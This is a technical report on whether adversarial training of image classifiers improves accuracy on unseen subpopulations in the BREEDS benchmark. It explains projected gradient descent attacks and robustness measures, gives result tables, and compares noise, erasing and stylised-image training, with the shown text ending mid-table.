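# Adversarial training and accuracy on unseen subpopulations

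## What the question is and how an answer is measured

Suppose a team trains an image classifier, a program that assigns each photograph one label from a fixed list, and every dog in the training photographs is a poodle or a terrier. The classifier then receives a photograph of a Dalmatian. The correct label is still "dog", but no training photograph showed a dog with that coat or build. The example comes from *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020), which describes the same difficulty for driving systems in unexpected weather and medical models used with a different diagnostic set-up.

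A subpopulation is a distinguishable kind of example within a class, such as poodles, terriers or Dalmatians within the class "dog". In a subpopulation shift, the training and test data contain different subpopulations, or the same ones in different proportions. This report covers the extreme case, where none of the test subpopulations appear in the training data. The data with the training subpopulations form the source domain, and the data with the unseen ones form the target domain. Source accuracy and target accuracy are the shares of images from each domain, not used in training, that the classifier labels correctly.

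An otherwise good classifier can fail on an image with a very small alteration, often invisible to people, that was chosen to do as much damage as possible. Adversarial training was developed to counter this by training the classifier on images altered in that way. Santurkar and colleagues tested directly whether it also improves accuracy on unseen subpopulations. They found that adversarially trained classifiers often kept a slightly larger fraction of their source accuracy on those subpopulations than standard classifiers did, but the difference was never more than a few percentage points. Most of the adversarially trained ones also lost some source accuracy, and few had a higher target accuracy than the standard classifier.

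Santurkar and colleagues describe adversarial training as a way to influence which features a classifier relies on, which gives some reason to expect it to affect accuracy on unseen subpopulations. If a small alteration to an image can erase a pattern, such as a fine texture, the pattern is of little use during training, and the classifier has to rely on something else, perhaps shape. Whether that helps depends on which features carry over to the new breeds, and the method doesn't guarantee that the features that survive small alterations will.

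### Training against the worst small change

Standard training looks for model parameters θ that make the average loss on unaltered training data small. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the model's output for image x departs from the correct label y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced this goal with a min-max problem, a form that they trace back to the work of the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1930s and 1940s:

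$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here D is the distribution of training examples, δ is an alteration added to the image, and S is the set of alterations that the trainer allows. The inner maximisation is an attack that looks for the allowed δ that raises the loss most for each image. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images. Under an l2 limit, S contains every δ whose Euclidean length is at most ε, the l2 budget, so the allowed altered images form a ball around the original.

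If the loss stays small everywhere in the ball, no allowed alteration can fool the model on that image, but this guarantees nothing about images outside the ball. With commonly used budgets, a photograph of a Dalmatian lies far outside the ball around any photograph of a poodle, so any benefit for unseen breeds would be a by-product of the training.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent, which despite its name climbs the loss here. One step under an l2 limit runs as follows, starting from the current alteration δₜ:

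$$g = \nabla_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta_t, y), \qquad z = \delta_t + \alpha\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}, \qquad \delta_{t+1} = z\cdot \min\!\Big(1, \frac{\varepsilon}{\lVert z\rVert_2}\Big)$$

The gradient g gives the direction, in the space of pixel values, in which the loss rises fastest. Dividing g by its length keeps only the direction, so every step covers the same distance α. The software library that Santurkar and colleagues used follows the same rule for l2 limits, according to robustness' *Input manipulation with pre-trained models*. If the result z lies outside the ball, the projection shrinks it to length ε without changing its direction; otherwise it leaves z unchanged.

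The weaker of the two settings in BREEDS uses a budget of 0.5 and a step of 0.4. For an image with only two pixels, the alteration would start at (0, 0). If the first gradient points along (0.6, 0.8), the first step leads to (0.24, 0.32), whose length of 0.4 is within the budget, so no projection is needed. If the gradient at that point is along (0.8, −0.6), the second step leads to (0.56, 0.08). Its length is about 0.57, so the projection scales it down to roughly (0.49, 0.07), on the edge of the ball. BREEDS used three such steps per image. Training then updates θ on the altered images, so each batch needs four gradient computations instead of the one in standard training.

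This recipe relies on two approximations. First, the attack may miss the worst alteration, because the loss has many separate local peaks inside the allowed set. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the peaks it reached had very similar heights, which suggests that a much worse alteration, if one exists, is hard to find by following gradients. Second, the update of θ treats the attack's δ as fixed. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions and exact maximisers. Neural network training meets neither condition, and the case for the shortcut is that the adversarial loss falls steadily in practice.

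The formulas of Mądry and colleagues are for a different limit, l-infinity, which caps the change to each pixel value separately. At each step, their attack therefore moves every value by the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of the gradient, and then clips any value that has changed by more than the limit. An l2 limit instead caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, however it is distributed among the values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each value ranges from 0 to 1, an l2 limit of 1 allows a change of about 0.0026 to every value, or a change from 0 to 1 in a single value. An l-infinity limit of 0.0026 would allow only the first of these changes.

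For the same reason, an ε measured in l2 can't be compared directly with one measured in l-infinity. In an illustration from *WITCHcraft* (2020), a presentation on attack algorithms, a standard network labels a cat as a traffic light after an alteration with an l2 length of 10, and again after one with an l-infinity size of 0.05. The value of ε also depends on the scale of the pixel values. Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with pixel values from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same budget is about 0.03.

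### Unseen subpopulations among other changes in the data

Much of the evidence on adversarial training concerns test images that differ from the training images in ways other than containing new kinds of object. The side-by-side comparison below uses the dog classifier to show these differences.

| Change between training and test | Example |
|---|---|
| Unseen subpopulations | Training has no Dalmatians; the test has them |
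| Rare subpopulations | Training has a handful of Dalmatians among thousands of poodles; the test has equal numbers |
| Broken spurious correlation | Nearly all training dogs stand on grass; the test dogs stand anywhere |
| Corruption | The test photographs show poodles and terriers, with added noise or blur |
| Newly collected dataset | Other people gather fresh photographs of dogs from other sources |

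A corruption degrades the picture without changing the object, so it is much closer to what adversarial training prepares a model for, an image plus a disturbance. It is harder to say what kind of shift a newly collected dataset represents, because breeds, lighting, cameras and the collectors' habits may all change at once, and a fall in accuracy does not reveal which of them caused it. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls a shift synthetic if it modifies existing images and natural if it uses only unmodified ones. By that definition, a test with new breeds is natural, even when researchers create it by splitting an existing dataset.

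The first three rows of the table all concern subpopulations, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, bring them into one scheme. They treat an image x as the product of core features, which determine the label, and attributes a, which do not. Bayes' theorem then splits the probability of a label into three factors:

$$P(y\mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y)$$

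The first factor is reliable because it is assumed to stay the same between training and test. The second reflects any bias in the attributes, and the third reflects any bias in how common the classes are. If dogs often appear on grass in the training data, the second factor is large for dogs on grass, and the model becomes overconfident that anything on grass is a dog. Grass is then a spurious feature, meaning one that merely accompanies the label. Yang and colleagues call the rarity of Dalmatians attribute imbalance. Having fewer dogs than other animals is class imbalance, which affects the third factor.

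Unseen subpopulations fall under what they call attribute generalisation, where P(a | y, x_core) is zero in training and positive in the test. If no training image of any class has the attribute, the numerator and the denominator of the second factor are both zero, and the training data do not determine their ratio at all. There is nothing to reweight. The model has to recognise the core features well enough to manage without help from the attribute. (The scheme also supposes that breed is separable from whatever makes a dog a dog. That is easier to grant for dogs than for a broad category such as "tool", whose members may share rather little that a camera can pick up.)

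Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets and compared their accuracy on the worst-off group in each dataset. They found that the specialised methods consistently improved on standard training under spurious correlations and class imbalance, but gave little gain under attribute imbalance and made no progress under attribute generalisation. Balancing or reweighting the samples when training only the final classifying part of a network raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 8.1 points under spurious correlations and 11.9 under class imbalance, but lowered it by 0.4 under attribute generalisation.

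Individual datasets show the same split, though less clearly. One method, which refits a network's last layer on balanced data, raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 89.0% on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with misleading land and water backgrounds. On Living17, one of the BREEDS tasks, the same method went from 27.7% to 26.3%. The best method on Living17 reached 33.1%, so "no progress" describes the overall pattern but not every result. Adversarial training was not among the 20 algorithms. The comparison shows that success against one type of subpopulation shift is weak evidence of success against another, and success against corruptions is weaker evidence still.

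### Three ways to measure robustness

Even with the right test images, target accuracy alone does not show whether a training method made a model more robust. A model may do better on Dalmatians because it is a better classifier overall. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two models. The first falls from 80% accuracy on the ordinary test set to 75% under a shift, and the second falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on both sets but loses 14 points, while the first loses 5.

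Santurkar and colleagues handle this with relative accuracy, the fraction of source accuracy that survives in the target domain:

$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{\text{target accuracy}}{\text{source accuracy}}$$

Taori and colleagues use two other measures. Effective robustness compares a model f with the trend among standard models. With acc₁ for ordinary accuracy and acc₂ for accuracy under the shift, it is

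$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f)),$$

where β(x) is the accuracy under shift that one would expect of a standard model with ordinary accuracy x. To obtain β, they convert each accuracy p to log(p/(1−p)) and fit a straight line through the standard models only. The conversion stretches the scale near its ends, so that a rise from 90% to 95% counts for as much as one from 50% to about 68%. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero.

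Relative robustness, which is easy to confuse with relative accuracy, compares a model f′ that has had some intervention, such as adversarial training, with the same model f without it:

$$\tau(f') = \text{acc}_2(f') - \text{acc}_2(f)$$

The table below gives the measures for the two models in the example. Effective robustness depends on a trend that the example does not include, so the table uses an assumed trend that predicts 65% and 76%. The last row treats the first model as the result of applying an intervention to the second.

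| Measure | First model (80% → 75%) | Second model (90% → 76%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under shift | 75% | 76% |
| Relative accuracy | 93.8% | 84.4% |
| Effective robustness (assumed trend) | +10 points | 0 |
| Relative robustness | −1 point | (the comparison model) |

The first model has higher relative accuracy. It also has higher effective robustness if the trend rises by more than one point between 80% and 90%. The second model is still the better choice for labeling the shifted images because it is more accurate on them.

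An intervention can also lower relative accuracy while achieving positive effective robustness. Suppose that standard models with 90% source accuracy reach 60% on the target, and that those with 80% reach 48%. If an intervention turns a model with 90% and 60% into one with 80% and 52%, its relative accuracy falls from 66.7% to 65%, while its effective robustness is +4 points and its relative robustness is −8 points. In BREEDS, too, the more accurate standard models typically kept a larger fraction of their accuracy. Where that holds, relative accuracy is the stricter test for a method that reduces source accuracy, because a less accurate standard model would have kept a smaller fraction anyway.

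Adversarial training usually lowers source accuracy, so the choice of measure matters. An intervention that lowers both source and target accuracy will still raise relative accuracy if source accuracy falls by the larger proportion, and it will still raise effective robustness if target accuracy falls by less than the trend predicts. In BREEDS, for example, adversarial training with a budget of 1 took a ResNet-50, a common image network, from 89.3% to 86.6% on the source and from 51.2% to 51.0% on the target in Entity-30, a task with 30 broad categories. The network had become no better at recognising unseen subpopulations, but its relative accuracy rose from 57.3% to 58.9% because source accuracy fell. Even a program that guesses at random has a relative accuracy of about 100%, since it is about equally inaccurate on the source and the target.

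Taori and colleagues therefore call an intervention useful only if both of their measures are positive. That standard is hard to apply in full to BREEDS, because any trend line would rest on very few points. Santurkar and colleagues trained six standard architectures, compared with the 78 standard models that Taori and colleagues collected. Relative robustness can be calculated without a trend line, from the target accuracies of the same architecture with and without adversarial training, which BREEDS provides.

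## Adversarial training on the BREEDS benchmark

Most image datasets record only the class of each photograph, which makes it hard to hold back one kind of dog for the test. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that researchers use to train and compare classifiers, makes this easier because many of its 1,000 labels are narrow, such as bloodhound, Pekinese and papillon. Santurkar and colleagues grouped such labels into broader classes, which they call superclasses, and treated the original labels as the subpopulations. A network could then be trained to recognize dogs from some breeds and tested on others, without new or altered photographs.

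Another advantage of using one dataset is that all the photographs come from the same collecting and labelling effort, so a drop in accuracy from seen to unseen breeds is mostly due to the change of breed rather than a change of camera or website.

### Building the tasks

ImageNet takes its labels from WordNet, a database that arranges the meanings of English words from general to specific. WordNet has nodes above "bloodhound", such as "dog" and "mammal", but Santurkar and colleagues give three reasons why using such nodes directly as superclasses works badly. Some nodes group things by function, so an umbrella and a roof are both "coverings" although they look nothing alike. The level of detail is uneven, and the branch under "dog" is 25 times as large as the branch under "cat". Finally, a word can have several parents, so one photograph could belong to two classes.

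An earlier automatic grouping by Huh, Agrawal and Efros had all of these problems. One of its groups, "organism", includes snakes, fish, insects, birds and dogs, while another, "produce", contains only fruit and vegetables. Its groups "covering" and "commodity" share 49 ImageNet labels.

Santurkar and colleagues therefore edited the hierarchy by hand. They deleted nodes unrelated to appearance, attached the orphaned labels to other parents, removed redundant levels, and added levels until categories of similar breadth were the same distance from the top. They also dropped labels that didn't fit anywhere. In the edited hierarchy, every category has exactly one parent.

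The rest of the procedure is automatic. It collects all the categories at a chosen depth, discards those with too few ImageNet labels beneath them, and randomly draws the same number of labels for each remaining category. It then randomly assigns half of each category's labels to the source domain and the other half to the target domain. Santurkar and colleagues made four tasks this way, each named after its part of the hierarchy and its number of superclasses.

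| Task | Labels per superclass (source + target) | Example superclass | In the source | In the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 10 + 10 | produce | broccoli, orange, fig and seven more | banana, lemon, mushroom and seven more |
| Entity-30 | 4 + 4 | tool | quill, combination lock, padlock, screw | fountain pen, screwdriver, shovel, torch |
| Living-17 | 2 + 2 | dog | bloodhound, Pekinese | Great Pyrenees, papillon |
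| Non-living-26 | 2 + 2 | hat | bearskin, bonnet | sombrero, cowboy hat |

The editing left some oddities. In Entity-30, the source labels for "footwear" include the maillot, a swimsuit, and the target labels include the knee pad and the Christmas stocking. For "fruit", networks train on strawberries, pineapples, jackfruit and Granny Smith apples, and are then tested on corn, buckeyes and acorns. A classifier that does not label an acorn as fruit has hardly missed anything in the image, so 100% is not a realistic ceiling for target accuracy. This matters less when comparing training methods, because every network is tested on the same subpopulations.

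### People and standard networks on the same tasks

To check that the superclasses make visual sense, Santurkar and colleagues hired people online to sort images. Each annotator saw 20 source images from each of two superclasses, without being told what the groups were, and then assigned 12 more images to one of the two groups. The researchers paired each superclass with three others chosen at random and had three annotators sort each set.

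The annotators did only a little worse when the 12 images showed unseen subpopulations instead of familiar ones. On Entity-30 and Living-17, the difference was within the confidence interval. They also did better with the edited superclasses than with groups taken from the unedited WordNet hierarchy, even on source images.

The most accurate standard network, a DenseNet-121, made the same two-way choices. It clearly beat the annotators on source images but fell below them on target images. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the annotators could recognize a group as dogs even when its name was hidden. They had seen dogs, bears and hats all their lives, while the network had only the source photographs. Their scores are good evidence that the superclasses are coherent groups, but not of how well a learner could do from the source images alone.

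On the full tasks, with 13 to 30 possible answers, six standard architectures lost more than 30% of their accuracy in most cases. ResNet-50 lost 32% of its source accuracy on Entity-13, 43% on Entity-30, 37% on Living-17 and 53% on Non-living-26. Even on Non-living-26, it labelled 42% of the target images correctly, where guessing would give about 4%, so much of what it had learnt carried over.

These percentages do not rank the tasks by how much the new subpopulations differ from the old ones. The unseen kinds in a narrow superclass such as "bear" resemble the seen ones more closely, but Living-17 has only two source labels per superclass to learn from, while Entity-13 has ten. The drop in accuracy also varied widely between superclasses within each task, although accuracy on source images was fairly even.

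The way labels are divided between source and target also makes a large difference. Besides the random splits, Santurkar and colleagues tried easier ones, in which source and target labels sit close together in the hierarchy, and harder ones, in which they sit far apart. Source accuracy was about the same for all three, but target accuracy was considerably lower with the harder splits. Their software, robustness, still offers the three options as "rand", "good" and "bad" (*Creating BREEDS subpopulation shift benchmarks*). The figures for adversarial training come from the random splits.

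### The adversarial training test

Santurkar and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on each task with standard training (ε = 0) and with adversarial training at l2 budgets of 0.5 and 1. They left out the other architectures because they lacked the computing power. Each attack took three steps, of size 0.4 for the smaller budget and 0.8 for the larger. The other settings matched standard training, including 300 passes through the data for the two Entity tasks and 450 for the other two.

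This gives 24 networks and 16 comparisons between an adversarially trained network and its standard counterpart. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals for target accuracy. The intervals for source accuracy are narrower, at ±0.6 to ±1.6 points. The relative accuracies can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Task | ε | ResNet-18 source | ResNet-18 target | ResNet-18 relative | ResNet-50 source | ResNet-50 target | ResNet-50 relative |
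|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 0 | 90.91 | 61.52 ± 1.23 | 67.7 | 91.54 | 62.48 ± 1.16 | 68.3 |
| | 0.5 | 89.23 | 61.10 ± 1.23 | 68.5 | 89.87 | 63.01 ± 1.15 | 70.1 |
| | 1 | 88.45 | 58.53 ± 1.26 | 66.2 | 89.71 | 61.21 ± 1.22 | 68.2 |
| Entity-30 | 0 | 87.88 | 49.96 ± 1.31 | 56.9 | 89.26 | 51.18 ± 1.24 | 57.3 |
| | 0.5 | 85.68 | 48.93 ± 1.34 | 57.1 | 87.51 | 50.72 ± 1.28 | 58.0 |
| | 1 | 84.23 | 47.66 ± 1.23 | 56.6 | 86.63 | 50.99 ± 1.27 | 58.9 |
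| Living-17 | 0 | 92.01 | 58.21 ± 2.32 | 63.3 | 92.40 | 58.22 ± 2.42 | 63.0 |
| | 0.5 | 90.35 | 55.79 ± 2.44 | 61.7 | 90.79 | 55.97 ± 2.38 | 61.6 |
| | 1 | 88.56 | 53.89 ± 2.36 | 60.9 | 89.64 | 54.64 ± 2.48 | 61.0 |
| Non-living-26 | 0 | 88.09 | 41.87 ± 2.01 | 47.5 | 88.13 | 41.82 ± 1.86 | 47.5 |
| | 0.5 | 86.28 | 41.02 ± 1.91 | 47.5 | 88.20 | 42.57 ± 2.03 | 48.3 |
| | 1 | 85.19 | 40.23 ± 1.92 | 47.2 | 86.17 | 41.69 ± 1.96 | 48.4 |

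Santurkar and colleagues reported the same accuracies and intervals in their August 2020 preprint and in the version published at ICLR in 2021. In the preprint, they wrote that gains in robustness "sometimes" come with a loss of source accuracy, and in the ICLR version they changed "sometimes" to "often". "Often" fits better, since source accuracy fell in 15 of the 16 comparisons.

Adversarial training did best with ResNet-50 on Entity-13 at a budget of 0.5. Source accuracy fell from 91.54% to 89.87%, but target accuracy rose from 62.48% to 63.01%, so relative accuracy (target accuracy divided by source accuracy) rose from about 68.3% to about 70.1%. With the same network and budget on Living-17, source accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 92.40% to 90.79%, but target accuracy fell by more, from 58.22% to 55.97%, and relative accuracy fell from 63.0% to 61.6%.

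Target accuracy rose in two of the 16 comparisons, both for ResNet-50 with the smaller budget. The gains were 0.53 points on Entity-13 and 0.75 on Non-living-26, both well inside the confidence intervals. With 50 test images per label, they amount to about 34 of 6,500 images and 20 of 2,600.

Some of the losses are less likely to be due to chance. A rough test is to check whether a loss exceeds the square root of the sum of the two squared margins of error, treating them as independent. For ResNet-18 on Entity-13 with a budget of 1, the loss is 2.99 points and the combined margin is ±1.76. By the same test, ResNet-18 also lost target accuracy on Entity-30 and Living-17 with that budget, and ResNet-50 did on Living-17, though only narrowly (3.58 points against ±3.46). None of the losses at the smaller budget exceeds its combined margin.

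### Are the gains "small, yet non-trivial"?

Santurkar and colleagues conclude that the defences they tried have a "small, yet non-trivial" effect on robustness to unseen subpopulations. They name two that improve it, adversarial training and erasing random patches of the training images.

"Small" is the right word for the effect of adversarial training, since the largest gain in relative accuracy is 1.9 points and the largest loss is 2.4. "Non-trivial" is harder to defend if it means a general improvement, because relative accuracy rose in seven comparisons, fell in seven, and moved by less than 0.05 points in the other two. The average change over all 16 is a loss of about 0.2 points.

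Adversarial training lowered source, target and relative accuracy on Living-17 for both networks and both budgets. The ResNet-50 results without Living-17 are better evidence of a real effect. Relative accuracy rose in five of those six comparisons and was unchanged in the sixth, with an average gain of about one point. Adversarial training may harm larger networks less, since it lowered target accuracy by an average of 2.0 points for ResNet-18 and only 0.8 for ResNet-50. But no reason was given in advance for excluding Living-17, and it is the task closest to the example of dog breeds.

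The confidence intervals don't settle the matter either. For the best case, ResNet-50 on Entity-13, the intervals of the four accuracies combine to roughly ±2.0 points around the gain of 1.9. No other change in relative accuracy, up or down, exceeds its combined interval. (This is somewhat too cautious. Two networks tested on the same photographs tend to fail on many of the same ones, so an analysis image by image could detect smaller differences. The published tables don't allow one.)

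It is more useful to compare adversarial training with a switch to another standard network. Santurkar and colleagues also trained a standard ResNet-34, which has the same basic design as ResNet-18 but more layers. Its relative accuracy is higher than ResNet-18's on all four tasks, by 1.5 points on Entity-13, 1.3 on Entity-30, 1.1 on Living-17 and 0.5 on Non-living-26. These gains are about as large as the better results for adversarial training, and they came with higher source accuracy.

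The standard ResNet-34 also had higher target accuracy than every adversarially trained network on every task. Its accuracy and that of the best adversarially trained network were 63.45% and 63.01% on Entity-13, 51.68% and 50.99% on Entity-30, 59.74% and 55.97% on Living-17, and 43.03% and 42.57% on Non-living-26. The margins are small except on Living-17, but these results give no reason to choose adversarial training if the only goal is to label photographs of unseen subpopulations.

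In the conference version, Santurkar and colleagues added that the gains are much smaller than those for other changes to the input, such as image corruptions, and that subpopulation shift may call for different tools.

### How the verdict depends on the measure

Relative accuracy may be too demanding a test here, because standard networks with lower source accuracy typically keep a smaller share of it on unseen subpopulations. Effective robustness accounts for this by comparing an adversarially trained network with a standard network that has the same source accuracy.

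Even without a fitted trend, that tendency gives part of the answer. On Entity-13, a standard network with 89.87% source accuracy would reach 61.3% on the target if it kept the same share of its source accuracy as the original ResNet-50, and less if weaker standard networks keep a smaller share. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 reached 63.0%, so its effective robustness would be at least 1.7 points. By the same reasoning, effective robustness must be positive whenever adversarial training lowers source accuracy and raises relative accuracy, provided that the trend passes through the standard version of the network.

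On Living-17, adversarial training with a budget of 0.5 lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 1.61 points on the source and 2.25 on the target, or 1.4 target points for each source point. Its effective robustness is positive only if standard networks lose more than 1.4 target points per source point as they get weaker. The standard ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 suggest that they do, since their accuracies differ by 0.82 points on the source and 1.53 on the target, a ratio of 1.9.

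The next table applies this to all 16 comparisons. The last column uses a separate trend line for each task, fitted to the three standard networks with published figures (ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50) after converting the accuracies as Taori and colleagues do. Three points are far too few for a reliable line, so this column is only an illustration. Each cell gives the result for ε = 0.5 and then for ε = 1, in percentage points.

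| Task and network | Change in target accuracy | Change in relative accuracy | Effective robustness (illustrative trend) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13, ResNet-18 | −0.42, −2.99 | +0.8, −1.5 | +2.9, +1.7 |
| Entity-13, ResNet-50 | +0.53, −1.27 | +1.9, 0.0 | +3.6, +2.1 |
| Entity-30, ResNet-18 | −1.03, −2.30 | +0.3, −0.3 | +0.8, +0.7 |
| Entity-30, ResNet-50 | −0.46, −0.19 | +0.6, +1.5 | +0.9, +2.0 |
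| Living-17, ResNet-18 | −2.42, −4.32 | −1.5, −2.4 | +0.6, +1.3 |
| Living-17, ResNet-50 | −2.25, −3.58 | −1.4, −2.1 | +0.1, +0.6 |
| Non-living-26, ResNet-18 | −0.85, −1.64 | 0.0, −0.3 | +0.4, +0.3 |
| Non-living-26, ResNet-50 | +0.75, −0.13 | +0.8, +0.9 | +0.7, +1.2 |

The same 24 networks thus support three different conclusions, depending on the measure. Adversarial training lowered target accuracy in 14 of 16 comparisons and had no consistent effect on relative accuracy. It improved effective robustness, calculated with this trend, every time, even on Living-17, where it had worsened every other measure.

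The third result is the least reliable. On each task, the source accuracies of the three standard networks lie within 1.6 points of each other, but some adversarially trained networks fall more than three points below the weakest of them, so the line is extrapolated well beyond the data. On Living-17, the fit depends almost entirely on ResNet-34. The standard ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 have target accuracies of 58.21% and 58.22%, so a line through those two alone is nearly flat. Using that line changes the effective robustness of ResNet-50 at a budget of 0.5 from +0.1 to −2.2 points. Santurkar and colleagues also plotted AlexNet, VGG-11 and DenseNet-121, which would make the trend more reliable, but they did not give the accuracies as numbers.

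If the trend is roughly right, the networks lost target accuracy mainly because adversarial training made them weaker classifiers in general, and what they did learn carried over slightly better than expected. That would be of some scientific interest, and it would make adversarial training more attractive if someone could remove the loss of source accuracy. It doesn't help a user choosing between the existing networks. Taori and colleagues require both effective robustness and the change in accuracy under shift to be positive, and only the two small gains for ResNet-50 meet that standard.

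### How much weight the numbers can bear

The intervals in the results table come from bootstrapping, which means recomputing the accuracy on many random resamples of the test images. They describe how much a score might change with other photographs of the same subpopulations, and the Living-17 result shows that they cover little else. The Living-17 target test has 1,700 images, according to *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025), a later paper that uses the task. At an accuracy of 58.21%, the standard formula for a proportion, which accounts only for the sampling of test images, gives ±2.34 points, close to the published ±2.32.

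Training the same network twice also gives different results, because the starting weights and the order of the images are random. The intervals don't include this variation, and the tables give one figure per setting, with no spread over repeated runs. This variation seems to matter, because the standard ResNet-50 has a lower target accuracy than the smaller ResNet-34 on all four tasks, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. On Non-living-26, its source accuracy is also 1.5 points lower than ResNet-34's and hardly above ResNet-18's.

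That ResNet-50 is the baseline for one of the two gains in target accuracy, and for the only comparison in which source accuracy did not fall. It may have been a poor run. If the standard ResNet-50 had done as well as ResNet-34 on Non-living-26, the gain of 0.75 points would have been a loss of about 0.5. Repeating each setting with several random seeds would show whether the run was unusually poor.

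The split into source and target labels is also random, and the results cover only one split per task. In Living-17 each superclass has only two target labels, so a different split could make the test noticeably easier or harder. The 16 comparisons are also not independent, because all four tasks draw on the same ImageNet labels and each standard network is the baseline for two comparisons. The seven gains and seven losses in relative accuracy therefore do not count as separate pieces of evidence.

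Santurkar and colleagues say that they did not search the settings thoroughly and that more tuning, for instance of the budget, might improve the results. Of the two budgets they tried, the smaller gave higher target accuracy in seven of eight cases. Target accuracy was lower than with standard training by an average of about 0.8 points at ε = 0.5 and 2.1 points at ε = 1. A still smaller budget would probably reduce this loss, but it would also bring the training closer to standard training, where the difference is zero by definition. A real gain would require target accuracy to rise above the standard level at some budget in between, and the only faint sign of this is in the figures for ResNet-50 on Entity-13 and Non-living-26.

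The tables also do not include accuracy on adversarially altered images, so it is unclear how well the networks withstood attacks or how the protection each gained relates to the change in its target accuracy. All the evidence comes from two fairly small networks, one form of attack limit and one collection of photographs. Santurkar and colleagues point out that their method works with any dataset that has a hierarchy of labels, so the test could be repeated on other datasets.

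A brief search found no later study that adversarially trained new networks on the BREEDS tasks. In the closest study, *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained generative classifiers on Living-17 and Entity-30 and compared them with the networks from BREEDS, including the adversarially trained ones, using the published accuracies for those networks. A generative classifier learns what images of each class look like, then chooses the class under which a new image is most probable. At a given source accuracy, the generative classifiers had higher target accuracy, with a much larger advantage on Entity-30 than on Living-17. This gives some indication of how much room for improvement there was, but it does not independently check the figures for adversarial training.

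Li and colleagues also cite BREEDS as evidence that robustness to adversarial changes does not translate into robustness to distribution shift. This reading is blunter than "small, yet non-trivial". It fits the target accuracies well but the relative accuracies of ResNet-50 less well. It also extends a result about unseen subpopulations to distribution shifts in general.

Anyone repeating the experiment can build the tasks with the published software, but should first check the example code in the robustness library's guide. As printed, the code creates the loader for the target images from the source dataset, so a test that copied it would measure source accuracy twice and show no loss of accuracy.

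## Noise, erased patches and stylised images on the same benchmark

Adversarial training is one of several ways to make certain features useless to a network during training. Santurkar and colleagues tried three others on the same four tasks: adding random noise, erasing random patches, and redrawing the training images in the style of artworks. Each removes different information, so the results also give some hints about which features carry over to unseen subpopulations. These experiments used ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, but only the ResNet-18 results can be compared directly with those for adversarial training.

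### What each defence does to an image

Gaussian noise adds a separate random number to every pixel value, here with a standard deviation of 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this makes the image very grainy. The noise hides fine patterns such as short fur, but large shapes remain visible because the noise mostly cancels out over many pixels. Its average over a patch of 10 by 10 pixels has a standard deviation of only 0.02. Training on such images therefore discourages a model from relying on fine texture.

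Random erasing blanks out a rectangle covering 2% to 33% of the picture in about half of the training images. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a square patch would have sides of roughly 32 to 129 pixels. If the patch covers a dog's face, the network has to use the legs, the tail or the coat. Erasing discourages dependence on any single part of the object, but it leaves the texture outside the patch intact.

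Training on stylised images makes texture an unreliable clue across the whole image. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) created the stylised version of ImageNet by giving each photograph the style of a painting chosen at random from 79,434. Large outlines usually survive, but a dog's fur may be replaced by unrelated brushstrokes. To check that this removes local clues, they trained networks that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels. The correct label was among such a network's five best guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet images and 10.0% of stylised ones.

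### Results for the three defences

All the accuracies below are for unaltered photographs. They are in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals for target accuracy.

| Task | Training | ResNet-18 source | ResNet-18 target | ResNet-18 relative | ResNet-34 source | ResNet-34 target | ResNet-34 relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | Standard | 90.91 | 61.52 ± 1.23 | 67.7 | 91.75 | 63.45 ± 1.13 | 69.2 |
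| | Erasing | 91.01 | 62.79 ± 1.27 | 69.0 | 91.76 | 62.71 ± 1.25 | 68.3 |
| | Noise | 77.00 | 47.90 ± 1.21 | 62.2 | 81.60 | 50.69 ± 1.28 | 62.1 |
| | Stylised | 76.85 | 50.18 ± 1.21 | 65.3 | 78.66 | 51.05 ± 1.30 | 64.9 |
| Entity-30 | Standard | 87.88 | 49.96 ± 1.31 | 56.9 | 88.81 | 51.68 ± 1.28 | 58.2 |
| | Erasing | 88.09 | 49.98 ± 1.31 | 56.7 | 89.07 | 51.04 ± 1.27 | 57.3 |
| | Noise | 74.12 | 35.79 ± 1.21 | 48.3 | 75.05 | 38.31 ± 1.26 | 51.0 |
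| | Stylised | 70.96 | 37.67 ± 1.21 | 53.1 | 72.51 | 38.98 ± 1.22 | 53.8 |
| Living-17 | Standard | 92.01 | 58.21 ± 2.32 | 63.3 | 92.83 | 59.74 ± 2.27 | 64.4 |
| | Erasing | 93.09 | 59.60 ± 2.40 | 64.0 | 92.96 | 61.13 ± 2.30 | 65.8 |
| | Noise | 80.13 | 46.16 ± 2.57 | 57.6 | 84.06 | 48.38 ± 2.44 | 57.6 |
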